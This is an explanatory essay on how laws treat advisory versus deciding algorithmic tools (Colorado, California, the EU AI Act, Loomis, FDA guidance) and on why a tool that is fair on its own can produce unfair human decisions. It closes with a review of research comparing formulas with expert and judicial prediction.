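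The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of October 2026 presume that a tool materially influenced a decision when the decision-maker reviewed its score or recommendation and the decision is consistent with it (Mondaq, *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules*, 2026). A company could rebut this with evidence that, for example, the person independently analysed substantial primary evidence, had the expertise and authority to decide otherwise, or reached a different outcome. Instructing staff to treat the output as authoritative would count against the company. In one of the draft's examples, a manager interviews every candidate for promotion and reviews their files, but the presumption still applies because the tool scored the candidates (National Law Review, *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*, 2026).

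Businesses objected to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to narrow it to the standard in the statute. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that speakers at an October hearing disagreed about cases where the software and an independent reviewer reach the same result. The objection has some force, because a careful officer who agrees with good software looks the same in the totals as a careless one, and the presumption treats them alike until the company produces evidence. But only the company could have that evidence, so it makes sense to ask the company for it.

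The department adopted final rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Enforcement may start later because Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law. The state can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

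The law would probably not apply to a county hotline like the one described earlier. It covers decisions about public benefits, but the department stated in October that the act does not apply to state and local governments.

### "Determinative" scores in sentencing

*State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on the role of a predictive tool, uses a much narrower test of how much weight the tool's output received. Police had connected Eric Loomis with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and a court convicted him of fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores for his risk of reoffending. The judge referred to them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

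Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret, that the sentence was not individual to him because the score described groups, and that the score took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. The court held that a score would raise a constitutional problem if it were the "determinative factor" in a sentence, but that a judge may consider it alongside other evidence and should feel free to disagree with it. The court also required reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including one that some studies had raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.

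The court accepted that the score had not been determinative largely because the trial judge explained that other factors supported the sentence and that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He may well have been right. But what he would have done without the score can't be observed, as with the officer's 290, and the only evidence here was the account of the judge whose reliance was in dispute. If a decision-maker can pass a test of how much weight a tool carried by describing his own reasoning, the test works much like one based on whether the tool is labelled advisory.

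Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. Her remark raises a question that the "determinative" test leaves out, which is whether a judge who cannot tell how a score was produced can disagree with it for good reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling still stands in Wisconsin and binds no other state.

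### What the reviewer is able to do

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology, which apply from 1 January 2027 to significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. The rules cover software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

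The loan officer meets the third of these requirements and perhaps the first. Unless ten seconds is enough to analyse a loan file, she fails the second, and the lender must notify applicants, explain the software on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. If she read the files properly, these rules would not require the lender to do any of this, however closely she followed the score.

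An earlier draft of the Californian rules would also have covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The regulator dropped those words in 2025, which excluded most advisory use. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the Californian and Colorado thresholds as "vastly different". For example, a lender with a diligent loan officer falls outside the Californian rules but is still covered by Colorado's.

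Some laws require only that the reviewer have authority, so the loan officer would satisfy them without reading any files. In *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"*, a blog post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, the legal scholar Talia Gillis cites Washington State's law on facial recognition, which requires "meaningful human review" but essentially defines this as review by someone with authority to alter the decision. She also cites a Canadian directive that requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases.

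Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include most tools for judging people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training as well as authority.

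These duties apply whether the tool advises or decides, so the lender can't avoid them by describing the score as advice. But it could comply on paper and change very little. An override button, a training course and a paragraph on automation bias would meet many of Article 14's design requirements, even if the officer kept clicking every ten seconds. Gillis adds that laws of this kind require a human decision-maker but provide for examining only the algorithm.

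The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports the deal lawmakers reached in May. The National Law Review reported in July that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

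### What the maker intends

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some tools that would otherwise count as high-risk. The maker may treat a tool as exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The tool must also meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
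- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The maker itself assesses whether its system qualifies for the exemption and documents its reasons. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and evaluating a person's economic situation or reliability from personal data is profiling. The tools discussed here, which give each applicant a credit or risk score, therefore can't qualify, even if the maker describes the score as preparation for the officer's judgment, much as SCHUFA did. Software that sorts application forms by type or flags missing pages might qualify.

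American law on medical software relies much more on intent. A 2016 statute exempts software that supports a doctor's decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the maker intends the doctor to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it. In its 2022 guidance on the criteria, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that exempt software should offer a list of options and should not direct the doctor to one. In its January 2026 revision, the agency said it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Software for urgent decisions is still not exempt, because a doctor with a patient in crisis has no time to review the basis for its recommendation.

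The change makes some sense, because a list padded with bad options doesn't help a doctor think. But it also removes one of the few outward signs that the doctor still had a choice, leaving mostly the maker's intention and the explanation on the screen. A rule that rewards makers for providing an explanation does some good even before anyone uses the software. But the software doesn't fail the test if doctors at a hospital accept every recommendation without opening the explanation.

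### Which tests a ten-second review can pass

| Test | Where it appears | Can the ten-second officer pass it? | What the lender or maker is tempted to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | FDA guidance; AI Act, Article 6(3), except for profiling | Yes, because nobody looks at her | Describe the tool as support |
| Weight | SCHUFA; Colorado; *Loomis* | No under SCHUFA's reasoning, if it extends to in-house tools, or in Colorado; yes under *Loomis* if she says other factors decided | Add overrides, or keep the score out of her sight |
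| Authority alone | Washington State; Canada | Yes | Give her an override button |
| Capacity and actual review | Regulators' reading of Article 22; the UK; California | No, if anyone checks | Write a procedure that nobody follows |

Companies are most tempted to call a deciding tool advisory where a law puts heavy duties on automated decisions but identifies them by the tool's label or by whether a person has formal authority over the outcome. Under a literal reading of Article 22, the lender avoids a prohibition if its officer spends 50 minutes on the files. Real review of the same files, at 20 minutes each, would take 100 hours. The advisory label carries some risk, since a customer may hold the company to it, as patients are trying to do in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

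Weight tests are harder to satisfy with words alone, but a lender can manipulate the numbers. If a regulator treats "almost all cases" as the mark of a decision, the lender could tell the officer to approve 30 of the 300 marked applicants, chosen at random. The software would then appear to be only advising, but the lender would make worse loans and the 30 would get no more consideration than the other applicants.

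Unlike the other two tests, a test of actual review can separate a careful officer from a careless one, but someone has to check how the officer reviewed the files. A company can easily produce a written procedure and a training certificate, and usually only the company can see how long its reviewers spent on each file, as was the case at Cigna until reporters obtained internal documents. Colorado requires companies to keep records for at least three years, but only those "reasonably necessary" to show compliance, and the statute does not mention review times.

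Colorado also uses a strict version of this test at a later stage. An applicant who has been refused can ask for meaningful human review, which the statute defines more fully than any other law here. The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the primary evidence, know the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". Companies must provide this review only where it is commercially reasonable, but one that refuses because of cost must justify the refusal with specific evidence. If 15 of the lender's 297 refused applicants asked, it would need five hours of real review a week, but it could still spend only ten seconds on each of the other 282.

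## Why can a fair prediction lead to an unfair decision?

Auditors usually test a tool's fairness by running past cases through it and comparing its predictions, or its errors, between groups. This checks just the software, and that is enough only if the tool decides every case by itself. If the tool advises a person, she combines its output with what she already believes, and she may treat the groups quite differently than the tool did.

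Suppose an employer is hiring for a job that involves a lot of spreadsheet work. New staff take a skills test marked out of 100, and a manager has to estimate each applicant's score in advance. Among applicants with the same qualifications, those under 40 average 61 and those over 40 average 59, so the true gap is 2 points. The manager believes the averages are 65 and 55, a gap of 10.

The employer can choose between two tools. A group-blind tool predicts the average score of past staff with the same qualifications, whatever their age. A group-aware tool averages only the past staff in the applicant's own age group. An employer worried about age discrimination would probably buy the blind one. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, studied when that choice backfires. (Talia Gillis also wrote the criticism of human-review laws described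 earlier.)

### A manager who exaggerates a real difference

Their formal model, which they circulated in 2021 and revised in 2023, concerns a decision-maker who sees a person's group, holds a mistaken belief about it, and receives a prediction. The example needs five quantities:

- *d* is the true gap between the groups' averages, here 2.
- *b* is the gap that the manager believes in, here 10.
- *s*² is the outcome variance, which measures how widely scores spread around the average within a group. Here it is 100, a standard deviation of 10 points.
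- *v* is the prior variance, which measures how unsure the manager is of each group's average before she sees the tool. Here it is 25, so she thinks she could easily be 5 points out.
- *m* is the number of past staff from each age group in the tool's training data.

The disparity to measure is the average difference in estimates between younger and older applicants who are alike in everything else the tool uses. Because the estimate stands in for the decision, the disparity is in decisions, not in error rates.

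If the tool decides, the blind tool produces a disparity of 0 because it gives both applicants the same estimate. The aware tool reproduces the true gap on average, so the disparity is *d*, or 2.

If the tool advises, the manager weighs its figure against her own belief. Suppose she does this as Bayes' rule prescribes, giving each source a weight that reflects its reliability. Her own belief then gets the weight

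*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *mv*)

and the tool's average gets the rest. With the aware tool, the gap in her estimates is *wb* + (1 − *w*)*d*. With the blind tool, it is simply *b*.

With 72 training cases, 36 from each age group, *w* = 100/(100 + 36 × 25) = 0.1. For a younger applicant, the aware tool shows 61 on average, and the manager estimates 0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 61 = 61.4. For an older applicant, it shows 59 on average, and she estimates 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 59 = 58.6. The gap has fallen from 10 to 2.8.

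The blind tool shows her 60 for both applicants. She already thought the overall average was 60, so she learns nothing and keeps her estimates of 65 and 55. If the tool had shown 62, she would have raised both estimates by 1.8 points and kept the 10-point gap. An overall average contains no information about the difference between the groups.

| Tool | Gap if it decides | Gap if it advises, 8 training cases | 72 cases | 800 cases |
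|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Group-aware | 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

So the blind tool gives the smaller gap if it decides and the larger gap if it advises. More data doesn't change this, because the manager is mistaken about something the blind tool never shows her.

The employer's choice between accuracy and equality also depends on whether the tool decides or advises. If the blind tool decides, its estimate is off by one point for each group, and the employer can remove that error only by accepting a gap of 2. If the blind tool advises, the manager's estimate is off by four points for each group. The aware tool with 800 cases removes nearly all of that error and most of the gap, so the employer no longer has to choose between accuracy and equality. These comparisons leave out the chance error in the averages themselves. In the abstract of a talk with the same title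 as the paper, Gillis (2025) makes the general point that assumptions about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness differ between assistance and automation.

### What if she believes something else?

The result depends heavily on what the manager believes. If she thinks that age makes no difference, *b* is 0, and the blind tool leaves her estimates equal. The aware tool now creates a gap of 1 point with 8 training cases and 1.8 points with 72. By this measure the blind tool is fairer for her, although her estimates are less accurate with it. To choose between the tools, an employer would have to know which way its managers are mistaken, and the managers themselves are unlikely to know.

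The gap also depends on how sure she is of her averages. If the prior variance is 1 instead of 25, she thinks they are probably right to within a point or so, and the aware tool only brings the gap down to 7.9 with 72 cases and 3.6 with 800. A manager who distrusts software, or who doesn't look at the screen, would behave in much the same way.

Information also won't help if the problem is her own preference. Suppose she knows that the true gap is 2 points but marks older applicants down by another 8 because she wants young colleagues. The gap is 10 again, and no tool that reports averages will change it.

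The blind tool leaves the gap at exactly 10 only because the manager is equally unsure about both age groups and the training data contain equal numbers of each. If she were certain about younger applicants and unsure about older ones, a surprising overall average would change only her view of the older ones, and the gap could grow or shrink.

Lastly, the average gap is only one measure of fairness, and it can mislead when the decision is yes or no. Suppose the manager interviews anyone whose estimate is at least 57. With the blind tool she interviews the younger applicant (65) and turns away the older one (55), while with the aware tool and 72 cases she interviews both (61.4 and 58.6). If the cut-off is 60, she turns away the older applicant with either tool, even though the aware tool cuts the gap between her estimates by nearly three-quarters.

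### The experiment on test scores

Gillis and colleagues also tested the idea on American adults recruited online. Each participant saw up to 12 profiles of people who had taken a six-question maths test in an earlier study. A profile gave the test-taker's gender and age, and whether they had a four-year degree. Participants guessed each test-taker's score and earned more for closer guesses.

Each participant also saw an average score from other test-takers, and the six conditions differed in whose scores went into it:

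| Average taken over test-takers with the same | Without gender | With gender |
|---|---|---|
| (no other trait) | 125 people | 125 people |
| Age range | 375 people | 375 people |
| Age range and degree | 125 people | 125 people |

These planned numbers total 1,250 people. The researchers registered their hypothesis in November 2022, two days before the experiment was due to start. They expected averages split by gender to raise people's guesses about women relative to those about men.

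The reported result is in line with this. According to Gillis's abstract, the experiment confirmed that omitting protected characteristics, such as gender, from a decision aid can have unintended consequences for fairness. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect.

Differences between the men and women in the profiles can't easily explain this result. The researchers used two sets of profiles, one a copy of the other with the genders switched, so the men and women whom participants assessed were alike in age and education. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a tool's effect on a gap can differ from the gap in the tool's own output. It gives weaker support to the story of the manager whose exaggerated belief the tool corrects, because the researchers planned to ask participants how well they thought they could predict and how far they had followed the average, but not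 what they had believed about men and women beforehand. The participants were also strangers guessing marks on a short quiz, with nobody's job at stake.

The work still seems unfinished. An abstract appeared in the proceedings of a 2022 conference, but Gillis (2024) listed the work in her CV as in progress, and she was still presenting it in June 2025.

### Equal error rates and a rational user

The manager's decisions were unequal partly because she was wrong about the facts. Morgan and Pass prove in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (2017) that even a decision-maker who is right about everything can have a reason to treat groups unequally, and that a tool's fairness can create that reason.

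They use two definitions. A tool gives "fair treatment" if, among people with the same true outcome, its output has the same distribution in every group. For a tool that only flags cases or leaves them unflagged, this means that every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A tool has "rational fairness" if someone who sees its output and the person's group never gains much by taking the group into account, whatever she wants to achieve.

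The hotline shows how the two can conflict. In the earlier example, 68 of the 500 northern reports and 32 of the 500 southern ones concerned children who would come to harm. Suppose the county replaces its score with a flag that has the same error rates in both regions, catching 75% of the children in danger and wrongly marking 25% of the others.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged children who would come to harm | 51 of 68 | 24 of 32 |
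| Flagged children who are safe | 108 of 432 | 117 of 468 |
| Chance of harm when flagged | 32% | 17% |

The screener can see where the family lives. If the county regards a missed child as four times as bad as a needless visit, she should investigate when the chance of harm exceeds 20%. So she investigates the flagged reports from the north, where the chance is above 20%, and closes those from the south, where it is below. The flag had a false negative rate of 25% in each region, but her decisions have a rate of 25% in the north and 100% in the south, where she misses all 32 children. Her decisions are correct by the county's own weights, because closing the flagged southern reports avoids 117 needless visits and misses 24 more children, which the county regards as equivalent to 96 needless visits.

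The reason is arithmetic that Morgan and Pass use in their proof, building on an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova had pointed out. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by the share of children in danger that the tool flags, divided by the share of safe children it flags, here 0.75/0.25 = 3. Fair treatment requires this multiplier to be the same everywhere. In the north the odds were 68 to 432, or about 0.16, and the flag raises them to 0.47. In the south they rise from 0.07 to 0.21. Multiplying different starting odds by the same number leaves them different, so a flag must indicate a higher risk in the north than in the south.

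The theorem is that a tool can have both properties, even approximately, only if the groups have nearly the same underlying rate of the outcome or the data separate the two kinds of case perfectly. The bound is fairly tight. In the example, northern children are about 2.1 times as likely as southern ones to be in danger. Unless the county's records could predict harm perfectly, any tool that kept its flag rates in the two regions within a factor of 1.2 of each other would leave some possible screener with at least about 3.7% to gain by using the region. The result also holds, with a looser bound, for predictions with more than two possible outcomes.

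The earlier hotline score was calibrated, so a score of 17 meant the same chance of harm in both regions, and a screener had no reason to look at the address. But its false positive rates were 35% in the north and 8% in the south. The county can choose a tool with unequal error rates, like this one, or a tool with equal error rates that gives screeners a reason to discriminate.

COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case, raises the same choice. Morgan and Pass cite the journalists' finding that 44.85% of black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high score, compared with 23.45% of white ones. They give overall reoffending rates of 56% for black defendants and 42% for white defendants. Researchers can adjust scores like this to equalize the error rates with only a small loss of accuracy. But by the same arithmetic, a high adjusted score would then mean a greater chance of reoffending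 for a black defendant than for a white one. A judge who knew this and wanted only to detain likely reoffenders would have a reason to consider race.

Morgan and Pass's phrase "forced to be discriminatory" is a little strong. Their definition of rational fairness covers every possible set of aims, so a tool fails it if even one kind of user would gain by discriminating, though a particular user may not gain. If the county regards a missed child as nine times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold falls to 10%, and the screener investigates every flagged report in both regions. A judge may also obey a law against using race even when that makes her decisions somewhat less accurate.

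The proof uses a simple game. A player chooses between a safe move, which always pays the same amount, and a risky one, which pays 1 if the person belongs to a certain class and nothing otherwise. If a given output from the tool corresponds to a higher chance of that class in one group than in another, someone can set the safe payment so that the risky move is better for the first group and the safe move is better for the second. A player who insists on treating the groups alike then does best by choosing between the moves at random, because this limits how far her payoff falls below the best possible in either group. A county is unlikely to tell its screeners to decide flagged reports this way.

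### When the combination beats both

Although the person has so far made outcomes less equal, she could also make them more equal, because she and the tool may do badly on different cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) analyses when this works and who gains from it.

In their model, cases come in types. For each type, the person has some average error when working alone, and the tool has its own. The error of the two together lies between these, depending on how much weight the person gives her own judgment. They illustrate this with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, with equal numbers of patients of two types. An error of 0.75 means being off by three-quarters of a grade on average.

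| | Doctor alone | Tool alone | Doctor using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor gives her own judgment 25% of the weight for type 1 patients, whom she judges poorly, and 75% for type 2 patients, whom she judges well. Together, she and the tool do better on average than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity. The difference in error between the two types is 0.8 for the doctor, 0.6 for the tool, and about 0.02 for the combination. This result depends on the doctor knowing when to trust the tool. If she gave her judgment and the tool's equal weight for every patient, the average error would be 0.625, worse than the tool alone.

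But type 2 patients are worse off than before the tool, since the error in their grades has risen from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the combination beats both the doctor and the tool, at least one type of patient gains nothing compared with the doctor working alone. If every type did gain, the tool would have to be better than the doctor on every type, because the combined error is always between the doctor's and the tool's. Any weight she gave to her own judgment would then make the result worse than the tool's, so the combination could not beat both.

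They also found cases in which the combination does better on average than either the person or the tool alone, yet has a wider spread. In one example with three types, the difference between the best- and worst-served is 0.80 for the person, 0.83 for the tool and 0.84 for the two together. The increase is tiny, but an auditor who had approved the person and the tool for keeping their spreads below 0.835 would have to fail the combination. The spread can't grow like this if the person is at least as good as the tool on one of the two extreme types (those with the highest and lowest combined error) and the tool is at least as good as the person on the other. A hospital with error figures for each type could check this before using the tool.

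A tool can also have the same error for two types of patient and still lead to decisions with unequal errors. If its error is 0.5 for both types, and a doctor whose own errors are 0.2 and 0.8 gives half the weight to the tool and half to their own judgment, the final decisions have errors of 0.35 and 0.65.

These results are about types of case, which need not match the groups that people care about. If men and women both include equal numbers of type 1 and type 2 patients, the average error falls from 0.75 to 0.45 for both sexes, and the conflict is between types that may have nothing to do with sex. It becomes a conflict between groups if, for example, the tool does worse on one group because that group's medical records contain less information. The model also assumes that a person using the tool never does better on a type than the better of the two would alone. A doctor who notices something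 because the tool made her look again would break that assumption, and then every type of patient could gain.

### Should the tool see the group, or should the person not?

The law may not allow the obvious repair in the manager's case, which is to let the tool use age. American employers generally may not treat an applicant over 40 worse because of her age, and a tool that lowers her predicted score by 2 points for that reason appears to do so. American lenders may not base credit decisions on race or sex. The rules aren't uniform, since the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* accepted a score that took the defendant's sex into account.

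The manager may not use age against an applicant either. But a rule that bans group data from software is much easier to enforce than one that bans stereotypes, because a lawyer can find the tool's use of age in its code but can't see the manager's beliefs about older people. In the example, the software rule removes the visible 2-point gap and leaves the hidden 10-point gap. This isn't a good reason to drop the rule, because the same model favours the blind tool when managers have no exaggerated beliefs. But an employer who obeys the rule can't assume that it has solved the problem.

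The alternative is to hide the applicant's group from the person making the decision. A manager who doesn't know an applicant's age can't apply a belief about it, and if the tool is also blind to age, the gap is 0. Hiding the group is difficult in practice, because CVs list graduation years, names often suggest a person's sex, and hotline screeners talk to callers who know the family.

Hiding the group also has a drawback when the groups differ. If the screener couldn't see the region, she would investigate every flagged report and miss 25 children instead of 49, but make 225 needless visits instead of 108. By the county's weights, that is worse by the equivalent of 21 needless visits. Many people would accept this to avoid leaving every endangered child in the south without help, which suggests that a weight of four for each missed child doesn't capture everything they care about.

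### Auditing the tool and auditing its use

An audit of the blind tool will find no gap, because the tool gives the same estimate to younger and older applicants with the same qualifications. The aware tool shows a gap of 2 and might fail. If the manager decides, however, the blind tool leaves a gap of 10 and the aware tool a gap of 2.8. The audit is accurate about both tools but ranks them in the wrong order for the employer's intended use. An audit of the hotline's flag would also correctly find equal error rates, but it would not show that screeners might miss every endangered child in the south.

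So a fairness audit of the software alone can certify a tool that decides, as long as the audit uses the threshold and the kinds of cases that the tool will have in actual use. Certifying a tool that advises requires measuring what people decide after they see its output and comparing those decisions between groups.

The experiment on test scores suggests a way to measure, before launch, how a tool changes people's judgments. The employer could give managers pairs of invented files that differ only in the applicant's age, show some managers the blind tool's figure, some the aware tool's and some no figure, and compare their estimates. A hotline could do the same with written reports, though these would leave out whatever a screener learns from the caller's voice. After launch, it helps if staff record a judgment before they see the score. Allegheny County required this of its screeners, so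 it could compare their first ratings with their later decisions, group by group, to see which way the tool had moved them.

An audit of how people use a tool is harder to reuse than an audit of the software. A vendor can test a tool once and send the results to 50 counties, but the counties employ different screeners, who hold different beliefs and may give different weight to missing a child in danger. A county where screeners underestimate the danger in the south and a county where they exaggerate it could buy the same tool and get opposite disparities. Even in one office, the audit's result may change when the staff do. An audit of the software alone can also reject a tool that would have been fair in use, because the people using it can improve on its decisions. In Allegheny, workers' decisions were less racially disparate than the tool's own would have been.

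The county also has to decide which disparity to look for. Its own files are enough to compare the shares of northern and southern reports that screeners investigate. Comparing error rates also requires knowing what would have happened to each child without a visit, which the county can't observe for the families it visited.

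## Can an automated system be trusted to decide alone?

An employer who worries about what managers do with a predictive tool could let the tool decide alone. An audit of the software would then cover the whole decision. Some psychologists have argued for something close to this for about 70 years, and most of the evidence supports them on the narrow question of whether tools or people predict better.

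### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole from three Illinois prisons. He counted how many of 21 facts about each offender, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, experts regarded as favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a large share of the cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for everyone.

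Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison of this kind. Paul Meehl had made the question famous in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" he meant weighing the facts in one's head, and by "statistical" he meant combining them with an explicit rule that gives the same answer every time. He found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the rule did as well as the expert or better in all of them. (Meehl had at first scored one study for the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

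In some comparisons of experts with rules, the experts had much more information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing each student and reading their test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form. A rule that used only an aptitude score and the high school record matched the counsellors for women and beat them for men.

William Grove and colleagues later collected 136 such studies, with 617 comparisons, and published their analysis in 2000. The studies included predictions about medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violations and bankruptcies. Grove's team counted one method as more accurate only if the difference was at least about as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64. In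 most studies the experts had information that the formula lacked, and the formula never had more information than the experts. The experts' training and experience made little difference.

Grove and Meehl suspect the eight wins for experts came from chance and from the extra facts, because those studies have nothing else in common. They think a tie should often count in the formula's favor, because the formula is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

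The average advantage is modest, though. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey that put it at *d* = 0.12, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that the rules were rarely better than clinical judgment at diagnosis. Rules that missed fewer sick patients generally labelled more healthy people as sick, and vice versa.

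All of this research compares a formula with a person who works without it. It doesn't measure what happens when the person sees the formula's answer before deciding, which is how organisations use most of the tools discussed so far. Grove and Meehl had heard clinicians say "we use both," and replied that if the equation predicts that Jones will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject him. They are right that someone who uses both needs a rule for disagreements, but as with the hotline's overrides, the rule needn't always favour the formula.

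The formulas also relied on people more than the tally shows. In a 1941 study, a scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It was right for about 81% of 343 patients, while the hospital's psychiatrists were right for about 45%. But staff had to rate each patient on the scale's 30 items, using the patient's history and a psychiatric examination. One item was whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale took over the job of combining the facts, but it still depended on the psychiatrists to collect them.

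### Why it is hard to compare a judge with an algorithm

Suppose a strict judge sees 1,000 defendants awaiting trial. She jails 200 and releases 800, of whom 112 fail to come back to court. An algorithm would also release 800, but 100 of them are people she jailed. A researcher can't tell whether the algorithm does better, because nobody knows how many of those 100 would have come back if they had been released. This problem, called selective labels, arises when outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way. For the same reason, the child-protection county couldn't work out its error rates for the families it visited.

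It isn't safe to guess from the records how many jailed defendants would have failed to return if released. Perhaps 10 in 100 released defendants with similar records fail to return. But the judge may have jailed these people because of something the records leave out, such as a remark about leaving the state, and in that case 50 in 100 of them might have failed to return.

The judge may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. If she releases a risky defendant because he is the only carer for two small children, a researcher who looks only at missed court dates will count the release as a mistake. Researchers call this the problem of omitted payoffs.

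*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, describes how Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) dealt with both problems in New York City. Kleinberg's team studied bail because the law there tells judges to consider only the defendant's risk, and not, for example, what punishment he deserves, which makes omitted payoffs a smaller problem. To deal with selective labels, the team relied on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were much more lenient than others.

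Suppose a lenient colleague also gets 1,000 defendants, who are similar on average to the strict judge's because the assignment is random. She releases 900, and 135 of them fail to return. Suppose also that the software would jail the 100 of those 900 it rates as riskiest, and that 45 of those 100 had failed to return.

| Who decides | Released | Failed to return | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
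| Strict judge | 800 | 112 | 14% |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 | 15% |
| Software, choosing from the lenient judge's 900 | 800 | 90 | 11% |

The software has released as many people as the strict judge, with 22 fewer failures. The researcher knows the outcomes because the lenient judge released all 800 of these people and the court recorded what they did. The method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg's team ran simulations for them under a range of assumptions about what the judges might have noticed.

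In simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in who was jailed.

These are upper estimates from simulations in which the algorithm's ranking settled every case, and they concern a machine-learning model that the researchers built themselves. Most tools that courts use are closer to Burgess's count. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, and they note that one such tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, would have made more errors deciding alone than the judges did.

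The New York study also suggests that judges put too much weight on the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Kleinberg's team also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better than they did. Such a model applies the judges' usual pattern without their departures from it, so those departures seem to have done more harm than good overall.

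One reason may be that judges have little chance to learn, since they never find out how the people they jailed would have behaved. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They did as well as the algorithms under conditions close to those of an earlier experiment, but worse on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right.

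### Mistakes that no set of aims can explain

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions, which works only if the judges want the same things and notice the same kinds of unrecorded facts. A judge who looks inaccurate might care more than others about keeping people out of jail. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied the same bail system one judge at a time and allowed for differences in their aims and private information.

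His test looks for cases that a judge put in the wrong order. Suppose she releases some defendants who have missed three court dates, and 40% of them fail to return. She also jails some defendants of the same race who have missed none. A researcher can calculate from other judges' records that at most 30% of the jailed group would have failed to return. However lenient or strict she is, she should jail the higher-risk group first. Private information can't justify her choice, because the 40% is the rate among defendants she released using everything she knew.

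Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes of this sort. The true share could be higher, because the test can't detect mistakes that an unusual set of aims would also explain. The estimate assumes that a defendant's race can affect a judge's aims, but that his record of missed court dates can affect only her forecast. Rambachan shows that without some assumption like this, any pattern of decisions could be rational.

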